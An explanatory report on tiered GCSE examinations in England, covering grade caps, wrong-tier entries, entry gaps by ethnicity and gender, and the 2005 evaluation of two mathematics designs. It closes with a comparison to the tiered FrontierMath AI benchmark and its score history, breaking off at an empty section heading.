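Good and Cresswell attached the condition that a grade available at more than one level must demand the same standard at each. If a C is easier to get on the lower papers, a teacher who forecasts perfectly still has a reason to enter a B candidate there. They had some evidence that standards did differ, and they found signs of a considerable number of wrong entries in the Joint 16+ examinations, forerunners of the GCSE. Their experiments are therefore much better evidence of what teachers can do than of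 what they do when a school's reputation depends on the results. Wilson and Gill express a similar reservation, noting that teachers in 1988 did not work under today's league tables.

A forecast grade only loosely determines the tier. Wilson and Gill describe research on 2012 entries in which about half of the candidates forecast a C in one science GCSE sat the higher tier, compared with about a third and a fifth in two mathematics syllabuses from the same board. Schools also set different thresholds. One head of department told Ofqual that the school entered pupils for higher-tier mathematics only if they were sure of a C and might get a B. Another school entered pupils on the borderline of a D.

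### Falling below the lowest grade

TES's *'Scandal' in maths blamed on tiering* (1998) reported that the proportion of mathematics candidates who got no grade rose from 2.1% to 5.2% (35,000 pupils) in summer 1998. That was about 21,000 more pupils than at the old rate. That year the higher tier stopped awarding grade D and the intermediate tier stopped awarding grade F, so work that would have earned those grades in 1997 now earned a U.

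David Burghes, a professor at Exeter University, noticed that the share of candidates with an F had fallen by 3 percentage points while the share with a U had risen by 3.1. He concluded that candidates had scored below the lowest grade available on the intermediate tier. The QCA, then the regulator, denied that the new rules explained the failures, and others blamed a shortage of mathematics teachers. Burghes's explanation is more convincing, because worse teaching would have lowered results along the whole scale, whereas the new rules would move candidates from F to U, as the totals show. But national totals cannot prove that the extra Us went to the kind of candidate who would previously have got an F, or show how many of them would have done better on the foundation papers.

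Something similar happened twenty years later in combined science, a new GCSE worth two ordinary ones. Candidates receive a double grade, from 9-9 and 9-8 down to 1-1. The higher tier normally stops at 4-4, with a narrow safety net of 4-3. While setting the first grade boundaries in 2018, the exam boards told the regulator that more higher-tier candidates than expected would get a U. The boards were confident about the standard for a 4-4 and thought some of these candidates should have been on the foundation tier, where the same standard of work would have earned a 3-3.

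Ofqual's *Summer 2018 GCSE, AS and A level exams* (2018) reports that, for that summer only, Ofqual allowed the boards to award a 3-3 on the higher tier. Senior examiners at each board read candidates' work to confirm that it was good enough. Ofqual also let the boards widen the 4-3 to a full grade's width, and do the same with the grade 3 in biology, chemistry, physics, French, German and Spanish. About a third of schools and colleges had some higher-tier candidates with a 3-3.

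Ofqual's counts of the pupils affected vary. In August 2018, TES's *GCSE results* put the number saved from a U at 4,700. Schools Week's *9,000 pupils were entered for the wrong science paper* reported a later analysis that found about 9,000 wrong entries. Ofqual's *GCSE combined science in summer 2020* (2020), a letter to heads of science, says that 11,000 would have gone without a grade if nobody had acted. The lowest figure may leave out candidates saved by the wider 4-3 grade, but that is a guess.

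According to Ofqual's analysis, the most likely cause was that some schools had not realised how the reform had changed the grades available on the higher tier. Under the letter grades, that tier had gone down to a D, with a narrow E below it, and together these matched the new grade 3 and the top of grade 2. The floor had risen, as it had in 1998, so entering a student who would have suited the higher tier a year earlier could now be a mistake.

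Examiners could recognise 3-3 work in the higher-tier scripts, so under the normal rules the boards would have discarded something they knew about these candidates. That isn't a good reason to lower the floor permanently, because a grade near the bottom of a hard paper rests on a handful of marks. Ofqual did not repeat the exception. In 2019 just under 4,500 of more than 140,000 higher-tier candidates in combined science got a U, about 3%, which Ofqual still considered high.

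### Why schools play safe

Until 2016 the government judged schools mainly by the share of pupils who got five GCSEs at grade C or above, including English and mathematics. A school got the same credit for a C as for an A and none for a D. About 70% of the teachers in Wilson and Gill's survey said the pressure to secure a C was important or very important when they chose a tier, and about 70% said the same of how hard a C seemed to be on each tier.

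The pressure led some teachers to choose the higher tier, where they thought a C was easier to get because the grade boundary was so low. Others thought foundation was safer. Both groups were choosing the tier with the best chance of a C, and gave less weight to a borderline pupil's chance of a B. Many further education colleges entered all their mathematics students for foundation except those who specifically needed a B.

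In 2016 the government changed its main measure of schools to Progress 8, which measures pupils' progress between 11 and 16 across eight subjects and counts mathematics twice. A school's score is now lower when a pupil gets a 5 instead of a 6. This should make the foundation tier less attractive, though most teachers in the 2014 survey had expected little effect on their entries. One school told Ofqual that it would still choose tiers based on whether the government came to treat a 4 or a 5 as a good pass.

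The new mathematics examination of 2017 gave schools another reason for caution, because its content was more demanding and teachers had no past papers or grade boundaries to judge it by. Ofqual interviewed 12 schools, nine of which could estimate their entries. Eight of the nine planned to increase the share of pupils on foundation, by 9 to 25 percentage points, and the other was a selective school that entered everybody for the higher tier. One teacher worried that the school was "stopping some kids from achieving more than they could be". Twelve schools are too few to represent the country, and they described their plans about nine months before final entries, but Ofqual later confirmed that schools in general had entered more pupils for foundation.

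Ofqual thought that the caution "appeared to have paid off", because fewer higher-tier candidates went ungraded in 2017 than in previous years. Ungraded results can reveal pupils who were entered for too hard a tier, but not those who were entered for too easy a one. If schools had entered every pupil for foundation, there would have been no ungraded higher-tier candidates, but no pupil could have got above a 5.

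Barrance's *Tiering in the GCSE* cites two attempts to estimate the other error, which Smith's inquiry did not count. In 2001, a team led by Jo-Anne Baird estimated that between 5% and 26% of the students it studied might have got a B if they had taken the higher tier. Wheadon and Béguin put the figure at 5% in 2010. Both estimates are partly guesses, because they rest on answers to foundation questions.

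Wilson and Dhawan (2013), as summarised by Wilson and Gill, found little evidence of capped results in GCSEs that pupils took unit by unit. Pupils could mix tiers and resit, so entering the wrong tier for one unit did less harm. The risk of a cap was greater when pupils took all their exams at the end of the course, as they do now.

### Black Caribbean pupils and the higher tiers

If schools misplaced pupils at random, the errors would fall evenly on every group. Strand (2012), in *The White British-Black Caribbean achievement gap*, tested whether they did, using a national survey of pupils who were 14 in 2004. The examinations were the national tests for that age group, not the GCSE, but they worked in the same way. Mathematics had four tiers and science had two, teachers chose the tier, and only the top tier gave access to the top level.

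The mathematics analysis covered 14,128 pupils, of whom 9,162 were White British and 545 Black Caribbean. Teachers entered 17.3% of the White British pupils and 5.5% of the Black Caribbean pupils for the top tier, and 21.1% and 35.0% for the lowest tier. In science, they entered 46.4% of White British pupils and 28.1% of Black Caribbean pupils for the higher tier.

Part of the gap reflected existing differences in attainment at age 11, so Strand added controls in stages. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the chance of entry divided by the chance of non-entry, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

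| What Strand held constant | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Test marks at 11 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Also sex, social class, mother's education, poverty, home ownership and single parenthood | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Also attitudes, homework, truancy, exclusion, special needs, school and neighbourhood | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Strand translates the last row as two Black Caribbean entries for every three by comparable White British pupils. That treats odds as rates and makes the gap look larger than it is for most pupils. If a White British pupil had a 50% chance of a higher-tier entry, an odds ratio of 0.65 would give a comparable Black Caribbean pupil a 39% chance, which is still a large difference between pupils with similar records. Pakistani and Bangladeshi pupils also had low entry rates, but in mathematics the gap disappeared once Strand allowed for marks at 11. Black African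 pupils were more likely to sit the higher mathematics tiers than White British pupils with the same earlier marks.

Strand could therefore rule out attainment at 11, poverty and a long list of measured attitudes as full explanations. He could not tell whether teachers were underestimating Black Caribbean pupils or correctly seeing that they had fallen behind since 11, and these pupils did make less progress than White British pupils between 11 and 14. He replies that marks at the two ages correlate so closely (0.89) that no other test taken at 14 could be expected to be a much better control. But marks can correlate closely across all pupils even when one small group falls below the general trend, as Black Caribbean pupils did.

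If teachers had placed Black Caribbean pupils too low, critics might also expect those pupils to get better marks than others in the same tier, but they mostly got lower marks than White British pupils in their tier. Strand answers that whatever had slowed their progress could lower their marks too, and that pupils may stop trying once they see from a low tier how little their teachers expect of them. Both explanations are possible, so the marks can't show whether teachers placed these pupils too low. Strand suggests that teachers' impressions of behaviour affect their judgement of ability. He had no measure of those impressions and no data on teaching sets, so he could not tell whether the gap arose when pupils were entered for a tier or years before.

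### Girls in the middle tier, boys at the bottom

The research on gender is older and does less to separate the factors involved. *Gender Bias in Examinations* (Stobart, Elwood and Quinlan, 1992) found significant differences between boys and girls in GCSE entries as well as results. In mathematics, schools placed a disproportionate number of girls in the intermediate tier. *Time to rethink the use of tiering in GCSEs?* (Barrance, 2022) summarises the finding that teachers saw girls as more anxious and thought they would struggle with the pressure of the higher papers. Pupils in the intermediate tier could not get an A or, until about 1994, a B.

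Boys were over-represented in the foundation tier, and Elwood and Murphy (2002) noted that the boys in it were more disaffected than the girls. Wilson and Gill, discussing that article, point out that these boys may have lost interest before their schools put them in the tier, so the tier may not have caused their disaffection.

Entry rates alone cannot show whether the girls in the intermediate tier would have coped with the higher papers. Strand's figures help a little because they compare 14-year-olds with the same marks at 11 and similar backgrounds. Among these pupils, a boy's odds of entry to a higher mathematics tier were 1.21 times a girl's. Strand also allowed for how able the pupils believed themselves to be, so a difference in confidence is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

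In *Gender and achievement* (2005), Elwood argues that tiered entry gives boys and girls unequal chances of success. The middle tier seems to have been much of the problem for girls in mathematics. Wilson and Dhawan found that in the 2012 examinations, after that tier had been removed, girls were less likely to sit the foundation tier than boys with the same earlier attainment.

### What pupils think of tiers

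Most pupils who sit tiered examinations approve of them. Barrance surveyed 1,600 pupils aged 15 and 16 in Northern Ireland and Wales in 2014 and 2015, when the highest grade available on the foundation tier in most subjects was a C. In Northern Ireland 86% said having different tiers was a good idea, as did 83% in Wales. Many explained that tiers gave weaker pupils a chance to do well, an argument the Cockcroft committee had made in 1982.

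The same pupils were less happy with the cap. In Northern Ireland 62% agreed that it was unfair for a C to be the highest foundation grade, as did 60% in Wales. Barrance admits that the word "unfair" in the question may have swayed them. The wording is less likely to explain the differences between tiers, since everybody answered the same question. In Wales 66% of pupils who mostly took foundation papers called the cap unfair, against 50% of those who mostly took higher papers. Some foundation pupils wrote that their tier made them feel stupid beside their friends. Such feelings may not change what most pupils aim for, since Wilson and Gill cite a 2013 study by Benton that found that tier had little effect on pupils' aspirations once other facts about them were taken into account.

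Approval also counts for less if pupils do not know the rules. In 2017 Barrance asked another 336 pupils in Wales, aged 14 and 15, about science, and a quarter did not know which tier they were in. Of those who said they were in foundation, 36% believed they could get a B or higher, although the highest grade available was a C. Of those who said they were in higher, 57% thought the lowest grade available was a C, although the tier also awarded a D. These pupils were in the first year of the course and may have learned the limits later, but by then changing tier would have been difficult. Among foundation pupils, 31% wanted to change tier, compared with 6% of higher-tier pupils. A pupil who wrongly believes that anything below a C on the higher tier means no grade has a strong reason to choose foundation. In Barrance's discussion groups, several pupils described foundation as the safe option.

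## Two replacements for the three-tier exam, compared in 2005

By 2005 the QCA had two designs to choose from, and both made a grade C available to every mathematics candidate, as the Smith inquiry had asked. The exam board OCR ran the first, the Pilot, for the regulator and had awarded grades on it since 2003. The Pilot's early results had worried the exam boards, and in summer 2005 four of them (AQA, Edexcel, OCR and the Welsh board WJEC) tried out the second design, the Trial, which was a mathematics version of the two-tier examination already used in other subjects.

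### How each design turned marks into a grade

In the Pilot, every candidate sat a middle paper for grades C and D only. Stronger candidates also sat a top paper for grades A* to B, and the others sat a bottom paper for grades E to G. Examiners graded each paper separately, and the candidate kept the better grade. A pupil who fell short of a B on the top paper could still get a C from the middle one.

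In the Trial, a candidate sat two papers on the same tier. The foundation tier covered grades C to G and the higher tier covered A* to D. The boards converted the marks from both papers and the coursework to a common scale, added them up and gave one grade for the total. Some questions appeared on both tiers to help examiners keep the standards for grades C and D consistent between the tiers.

In both designs, candidates could earn A* to D with the harder papers and C to G with the easier ones, which raised the foundation tier's grade ceiling from D to C. The designs differed in the evidence behind a grade. A Pilot grade came from a single paper written for two or three grades and could be earned in only one way, whereas a Trial grade came from two papers written for five grades, and a C could come from either tier.

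Examiners call the Pilot's design "adjacent levels", and Scotland used a version of it for its Standard Grade examinations. Ofqual's technical paper of 2013 describes it alongside another alternative, "core plus extension", in which every candidate sits a core paper and abler candidates can add an extension paper that leads to the highest grades. Both designs make the choice of papers less risky, because a candidate who does badly on the harder paper still has the result from the other one.

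The drawback is that candidates spend time on unsuitable questions. On the Pilot's middle paper in 2005, more than 10% of candidates scored at least 87 out of 100, a quarter scored 23 or less, and the most common mark was 20. In *Moving to two-tier GCSE mathematics examinations*, their evaluation for the QCA, Stobart and colleagues attribute this unusually flat spread to three groups taking the same paper. The A and B candidates were bunched near the top, the E to G candidates near the bottom, and only those in between faced questions meant for them. The paper therefore had a question ceiling for one group and a floor for another, and it took up two of each candidate's four hours of exam time.

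### What the evaluators could compare

The evaluators had Trial and three-tier grades for 9,597 candidates. They also had results for 740 candidates, from eight schools, whom OCR had entered for both the Pilot and the Trial. They received questionnaires about the Trial from 1,575 pupils and 93 teachers, and questionnaires from 430 pupils and ten teachers who had experienced both designs.

The Trial was rushed. Schools signed up in March or April 2005, when pupils had nearly finished courses for the three-tier examination. Three of the four boards held it at the end of the examination season, sometimes a week after a pupil's other GCSEs had finished. Candidates kept whichever grade was better, so a poor result could not lower their grade. Of the 740 who entered for both designs, 107 got a U on the Trial and a grade on the Pilot, which may reflect attendance and effort more than the papers.

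About two-thirds of the 9,597 candidates got the same grade on the Trial as on the three-tier examination. The share ranged from 57% at OCR to 73% at Edexcel. Trial grades were lower on average, and when the evaluators adjusted them so that the overall distributions matched, agreement rose to around 70%.

That still leaves three candidates in ten with a different grade, but much of the disagreement could be chance. Suppose an examination gives 83% of candidates the grade they deserve, and the rest are equally likely to get one grade too high or one too low. Two such examinations, with independent errors, would agree for about 70% of candidates even if they had identical tiers. Stobart and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable grading explains part of the gap and that they had no estimate of how much. We therefore can't tell from the 70% agreement how many pupils would have gained or lost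 from the change in design.

The comparison between the Pilot and the Trial is harder to interpret. Only half of the 740 candidates got the same grade on both, with 332 doing better on the Pilot and 34 on the Trial. Most of that imbalance came from the Trial's stricter grading and large number of U grades. The evaluators then put the two sets of grades on the same distribution and compared pupils with the same results in the national tests at 14. Pupils at level 6 or below in those tests had a better chance of a higher grade on the Trial. The Pilot favoured only those at the very top, most of whom would have got the same grade on either exam.

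Of the 430 pupils who returned questionnaires after sitting both designs, 69% preferred the Trial and 28% preferred the Pilot. Those who chose the Trial often did so because easier questions at the start had built up their confidence. Among pupils who had prepared for the three-tier examination, 60% preferred the Trial to the old examination. But about two-thirds of those who had studied for the intermediate tier and then sat the Trial's higher papers preferred the old examination, and many complained of questions on topics, such as vectors, that they had not been taught.

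The teachers who knew both designs were divided. Some liked the Pilot because it let them concentrate on the topics for a pupil's target grades. In the schools the evaluators visited, that had come to mean algebra for the higher candidates and arithmetic for the foundation candidates, with Pythagoras's theorem classed as a grade B topic. This made planning easier but narrowed what each group learned, a complaint already made about the three-tier exam.

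Schools had placed a disproportionate number of girls in the intermediate tier. In the Pilot schools, 34% of girls had considered taking mathematics at A level, compared with 23% of girls on three-tier courses. About a third of boys had considered it in both groups. The evaluators suggest that teachers who had to choose between two sets of papers gave more girls the harder ones. But the schools were not assigned to the Pilot at random, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

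### A grade B for a quarter of the marks

On the Pilot's top paper, a B required 14% of the marks in 2003, 18% in 2004 and 24% in 2005. Newspapers found the early figures absurd. In TES's *New maths GCSE risks 'dumbed-down' label*, a spokesman for the board replied that questions had to be aimed at particular grades, and that a pupil who answered a high proportion of the B-grade problems deserved a B.

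The argument is sound, but the boundaries were too low to support it. In 2003 and 2004 a third of the marks were for questions at each of the grades B, A and A*, so three-quarters of the B marks made up 25% of the paper. The boundary of 14% was equal to only 42% of the B marks. In April 2005 the QCA raised the share for grade B to half the paper. The new boundary of 24% was equal to 48% of the B marks, down slightly from 54% the year before. The boundary was higher in 2005 mainly because the paper was easier.

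Even then, more than a quarter of the candidates who sat the top paper missed a B. Those who just reached it had 30 marks out of 126, which they could have collected from parts of many questions. A B also covered scores from 24% to 55%, so it grouped candidates whose work was very different.

Discarding one of the two papers in the Pilot changed few grades. When the evaluators regraded 7,420 Pilot candidates on the total of both papers, holding the share of each grade constant, 95% kept their grade. Of the 368 whose grade changed, 80 moved from C to B and 97 from B to C. But the two calculations share many marks, so they were likely to agree closely.

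Bramley's 2014 simulation compared adjacent levels with tiered designs more directly and found that adjacent levels were less reliable. But he thought their grades gave a stronger indication of what a candidate could do and could be interpreted without knowing which papers the candidate had taken. The first advantage depends on whether examiners can write a paper that contains only C and D questions.

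### Whether a question can be aimed at one grade

The evaluators tested this on the Pilot papers of 2005. They measured a question's difficulty by the average share of its marks that candidates earned, adjusted for the candidates' ability. Four questions on the middle paper were harder than ten of the 25 on the top paper, and six questions on the middle paper were easier than at least two on the bottom paper.

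Some overlap is natural, since the hardest C question ought to be close in difficulty to the easiest B question. But the ten questions made up 40% of the top paper, so the four were well above the border in difficulty. The comparison is fairly reliable, because everyone who sat the top paper had also sat the middle paper.

On the whole, questions became harder from one paper to the next. Examiners could aim a paper at a range of grades, but they could not rely on any particular question to match the grade they had written it for. One reason is that the questions, unlike those in the national curriculum tests, had not been tried out on pupils beforehand. Another is that the QCA's official guidance described the expected level of work only for grades A, C and F, as Seldon (2007) explains in *Targeting questions to grades in GCSE Mathematics B*, a paper for the exam board AQA. An examiner who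 wanted a B question had to judge what lay between an A and a C.

A question's difficulty also depends on who is answering it. Examiners at OCR's meeting noticed that D candidates often got typical D questions wrong but picked up marks on harder ones. Some schools also seemed to have taught trigonometry at the expense of algebra, so a trigonometry question could be a B question in one school and a C question in another. The evaluators concluded that no single mathematical ability lay behind the results, because a single underlying factor accounted for only 26%, 53% and 39% of the variation in marks on the three papers. This evidence is weaker, because answers to individual questions contain a lot of chance variation that no factor could explain.

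Better questions would not have removed the problem entirely. In the one-parameter model, a candidate one logit below a question's difficulty still has a 27% chance of getting it right. Even if a question is at grade B, meaning that B candidates usually get it right and C candidates usually don't, one right answer can't show that a candidate is at grade B. Only a total over many questions can do that, and the total doesn't show which questions the marks came from.

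AQA's Trial papers also had questions that were too hard for their intended grade, but these mattered less because they still fell within the wide range of grades each paper covered. The Pilot's middle paper alone decided who got a C, the grade most pupils cared about, so such a question there could change that result.

The boards still missed their targets after the change to two tiers. Ofqual's *The new GCSE mathematics examinations* (2009), a check on the first papers, found that two AQA foundation questions meant for grade E were too hard. Even candidates on the border between C and D did badly on them. Only 9% of candidates earned any marks on one higher-tier question, which was outside the syllabus.

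### The capped candidates, with a C open to them

The Trial could have been a good test of the old grade ceiling. Pupils from foundation courses sat one examination capped at grade D and, within weeks, another where they could get a C. Nearly all of those surveyed took the Trial's foundation papers. If many had got a C, that would have suggested that the cap had been hiding their ability.

The evaluation's main findings do not include the number who did, and that number would not have settled the question anyway. At OCR's grading meeting, the chair of examiners told the panel to give the Trial candidates roughly the same spread of grades as they had received in their other mathematics GCSE. Someone pointed out that a higher proportion of Cs might be expected because foundation candidates could now get one, but the meeting ruled this out. In the panel's figures, 63.5% of the candidates had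 a C or better in their other examination, and the chosen boundaries gave 63.8% a C or better in the Trial, so in effect a foundation pupil could gain a C only if another candidate lost one.

The rule overrode examiners' judgement of the scripts. They had judged that a C should require three more marks on each paper than the final boundary did, and had proposed 35 marks for an F on the first foundation paper, where the final boundary was 42. The motive for the rule was reasonable, since examiners without earlier papers to compare could not easily tell better candidates from easier questions, and pupils should not gain or lose because they were the first to sit a new examination. Boards still use a related method. Ofqual's *Awarding and Comparable Outcomes* (2017) explains how they predict the year's grades from pupils' test results at 11 and the grades that similar pupils got in an earlier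 year.

The evaluators attended only OCR's meetings, so the other three boards may have reasoned differently. But the evaluators then adjusted all four boards' results to match the three-tier distribution, which would have removed any overall rise in Cs.

A breakdown by tier could still have shown how many foundation pupils overtook intermediate pupils in the competition for a fixed number of Cs, but it would have been a poor measure of what the foundation pupils could do. Their teachers had prepared them for work at grade D and below, so some may have failed on topics they could have learned. Others could have got a C without showing any C-grade work, if they were very accurate on the easy questions. On OCR's foundation papers, 75% of the marks were for work at grades F and G, and a C took 69 marks out of 100 on one paper and 72 on the other.

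The new design also lowered the ceiling for some pupils. About half of the intermediate pupils in the survey sat the Trial's foundation papers, where the highest grade was C instead of B. Of the schools that commented on pupils with a predicted C, half entered them for the higher tier to give them a chance of a B, and the other half chose foundation to make sure of the C.

### Overlapping tiers, and their price at the top

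The QCA chose the Trial's design, as Paton reported. Stobart and colleagues had not recommended either design. They thought the choice depended on the examination's purpose, because the Trial gave most 16-year-olds a better experience, while the Pilot stretched the few who might go on to A level. The Trial also matched the other tiered subjects, which made it simpler for schools to run and for parents to understand.

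OCR's examiners had worked on both designs and preferred the Pilot because its top paper was more demanding. The division of marks on each design's hardest papers shows how large the difference was.

| Hardest papers | Marks for grades C and D | Marks for grade B | Marks for grades A and A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-tier higher, 2004 | 25% (C only) | 25% | 50% |
| Pilot top paper, 2005 | None | 50% | 50% |
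| OCR's Trial higher tier, 2005 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Two-tier higher, 2008 | 50% | 20–25% | 25–30% |

In OCR's Trial, 80% of the marks on the higher tier were for work at grade B or below. An A required 67 marks out of 100 on one paper and 77 on the other, so a candidate could get an A without answering any A-grade questions. Examiners worried that even an A* was possible without any marks on the one A* question, and the chief examiner said that the tier would have to be made harder. Teachers called the papers too easy in 36% of their comments on the Trial's higher tier, compared with 4% for the three-tier higher papers.

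In practice, few candidates can have got their A this way, since strong pupils also dropped marks on easy questions. The Pilot had a similar weakness, since an A* on its top paper required 79% of the marks and questions at grades A and B carried 80%. But the Trial papers had so little A-grade work that the difference between a B and an A depended largely on who made fewer mistakes. Although the tier had no formal cap, it had moved closer to a question ceiling.

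The press overstated this. TES's *Maths dumbed down at GCSE* reported that ministers were going ahead although experts had concluded that nobody could tell from a grade how much mathematics a pupil knew. But the evaluators had written that a grade A placed a candidate in the top 20% of the group "with some confidence". They were unsure which particular skills the candidate had, and they had the same doubt about the Pilot.

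By the first full examination in 2008, the rules had shifted slightly back in favour of the strongest pupils, with 25% to 30% of written-paper marks for the top two grades. Coursework counted for a fifth of the final result. TES's *Climbing the grade ladder with the new tier system* pointed out that, at the 25% minimum, A and A* questions would carry no more weight than coursework, since a quarter of the remaining 80% is also a fifth. Many teachers distrusted coursework because pupils could find model answers on the internet.

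### What the 2008 papers demanded

For Ofqual's *Review of Standards in GCSE Mathematics* (2012), 13 specialists compared the 2004 and 2008 examinations. They judged the higher tier less demanding in 2008, because half its marks now had to be for grades C and D. They judged the foundation tier more demanding, because teachers now had to cover C-grade material and examiners had to test it.

The meaning of an A* changed most. In 2004 it depended on solving long problems without help, but in 2008 it took very high accuracy on many simpler questions as well as some success on the hard ones. The reviewers saw the same shift beginning at grade A. The two-tier design was partly responsible, because examiners had more grades and topics to fit in and broke some problems into short steps. But the reviewers thought the way examiners wrote questions was the larger cause and would have made the papers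 less demanding by itself.

The results at grade C were mixed. The boundary on the old higher papers had been so low that a C showed little about what a pupil could do. With half of the new higher papers at grades C and D, the boundary rose and the grade became a better measure. On the foundation papers, however, a C now meant what the reviewers called "impressive accuracy" on easy work plus some success at grade C. They thought the two ways of getting a C differed more in 2008 than the intermediate and higher routes had in 2004. So the reform gave everybody access to the grade but made it less uniform, as Porkess had warned that overlapping tiers would.

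The reviewers had syllabuses, questions and mark schemes for both 2004 and 2008, but no candidates' scripts from 2004. They could show that the questions had changed, but they could not compare candidates' work to see whether an A candidate in 2008 knew less than one in 2004.

The reviewers were most positive about OCR, which had kept something like the Pilot's idea inside the new tiers. Its candidates sat two short module tests, chosen from ten that each covered one or two grades, as well as a final paper for the whole tier. The modules let the strongest pupils attempt hard, unstructured questions, and the reviewers credited the modules with helping to maintain standards.

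### Tiers after 2012

In 2012 the government proposed to abolish tiers. According to Oates, this caused an outcry, partly from people who feared a return to the division between the O level and the CSE. Mathematics kept its overlapping tiers, even when number grades replaced letter grades in 2017.

A 4 begins at the same standard as the old C, so the foundation ceiling, now a 5, is one grade higher than before. The exam board Pearson Edexcel tells schools that its foundation papers now start and finish at a higher level than the old ones. Lee and Sirl report in *GCSE maths charting grades participation age* that 70% of all grade 4s and 33% of all grade 5s in summer 2023 came from the foundation tier. The easier papers once could not award the grade treated as a pass but are now the usual way to get it, though many candidates who pass this way would have sat the intermediate papers before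 2008.

Wales introduced a new mathematics GCSE with three tiers in 2015, seven years after England's first two-tier papers.

England's education department intends schools to start teaching new GCSEs in 2029 or 2030, and Ofqual expects pupils to sit the present ones until 2030 or 2031 (*Proposed changes to the assessment of mathematics, physics and combined science GCSEs*, 2026). Tiering is under review as part of this reform. The department is also revising what pupils must learn, as Ofqual notes in its decision on formula sheets. This matters for tiering because the case for tiers in mathematics has rested partly on content that only higher-tier pupils study.

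Ofqual's *Qualification reform hub* describes the government's approach to GCSEs as "evolution not revolution" and says that a typical pupil with eight or nine GCSEs will spend two and a half to three hours less in exams, or about 20 minutes less per subject. Shorter papers make it harder to remove tiers, because a single paper for everybody would need to be longer to be as reliable as tiered papers.

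Researchers still don't know whether the present ceiling holds pupils back. A team at Sheffield Hallam University has funding to study whether Ofqual's advice on foundation entry caps some pupils, particularly those from poorer families. The team's information sheet, *Evaluating approaches to improve maths teaching and learning in secondary schools*, notes a lack of recent evidence.

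## FrontierMath: a four-tier AI benchmark from near zero to near full marks

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, sorted like GCSE questions into tiers of rising difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, released it in November 2024. A GCSE pupil sits only one tier, which limits the grade, but an AI model can attempt every FrontierMath tier. Its score on each is the share of problems it solved, up to 100%. FrontierMath therefore has no tier entry and no grade ceiling. It did have a floor at first, and it has a question ceiling now. Mistakes in the problems also held scores down for a year and a half.

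### How Epoch built the test

When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark, older tests had become too easy: the best models already scored above 90% on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, including professors, olympiad question writers and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

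Each FrontierMath problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have been trained on it, and a computer had to be able to check the answer. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, which may be a whole number, a matrix or a formula. A script compares this with the problem writer's answer and gives one point or none. Problem writers chose large numbers or complicated objects as answers to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%, so the floor is close to zero, unlike that of a multiple-choice test. The drawback is that a model gets nothing if it makes one slip at the end of a long argument, whereas a GCSE examiner can give marks for method.

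The first 300 problems came in three tiers. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a small piece of research and condensing it into one question with a checkable answer. Epoch once wrote that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

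The tiers rest on mathematicians' judgement of what is difficult, much as GCSE examiners aimed their questions at particular grades.

### Who can see the problems

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians did not know an AI company was sponsoring their work. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship and did not have it when the benchmark came out.

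Twelve of the problems are public and don't count towards scores. In the first version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 scored problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It could also see 28 of the 48 scored problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20.

OpenAI's models did worse on the Tier 4 problems the company can see than on the hidden ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had benefited from this access. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 visible problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 hidden ones (50%), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. Epoch saw no evidence in GPT-5.2 Pro's result of overfitting, where a model has simply learned the test. This is reassuring, though the hidden problems may just be easier. Checking whether other companies' models show the same gap would be a stronger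 test.

### From three problems to forty

When Tier 4 opened, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved three of the 48 problems. Wolf (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 at 0% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. By October 2025, GPT-5 Pro had reached 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead Epoch AI called statistically insignificant in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

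On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the problem set with a corrected second version. That day's issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed that model at 97.6%.

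| Date | Model | Version | Tier 4 | Tiers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 1 | 6% (3 of 48) | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% (6 of 48) | |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% (9 of 48) | 38% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% (15 of 48) | |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% (18 of 48) | 50% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% (36 of 41) | 87% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 98% (40 of 41) | |

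Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, because Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems between them.

GPT-6 Astra missed one problem in its scored run. But 量子位 reports that the model solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, so every problem in the tier has now been solved by at least one model. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after it opened.

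### How much 41 problems can show

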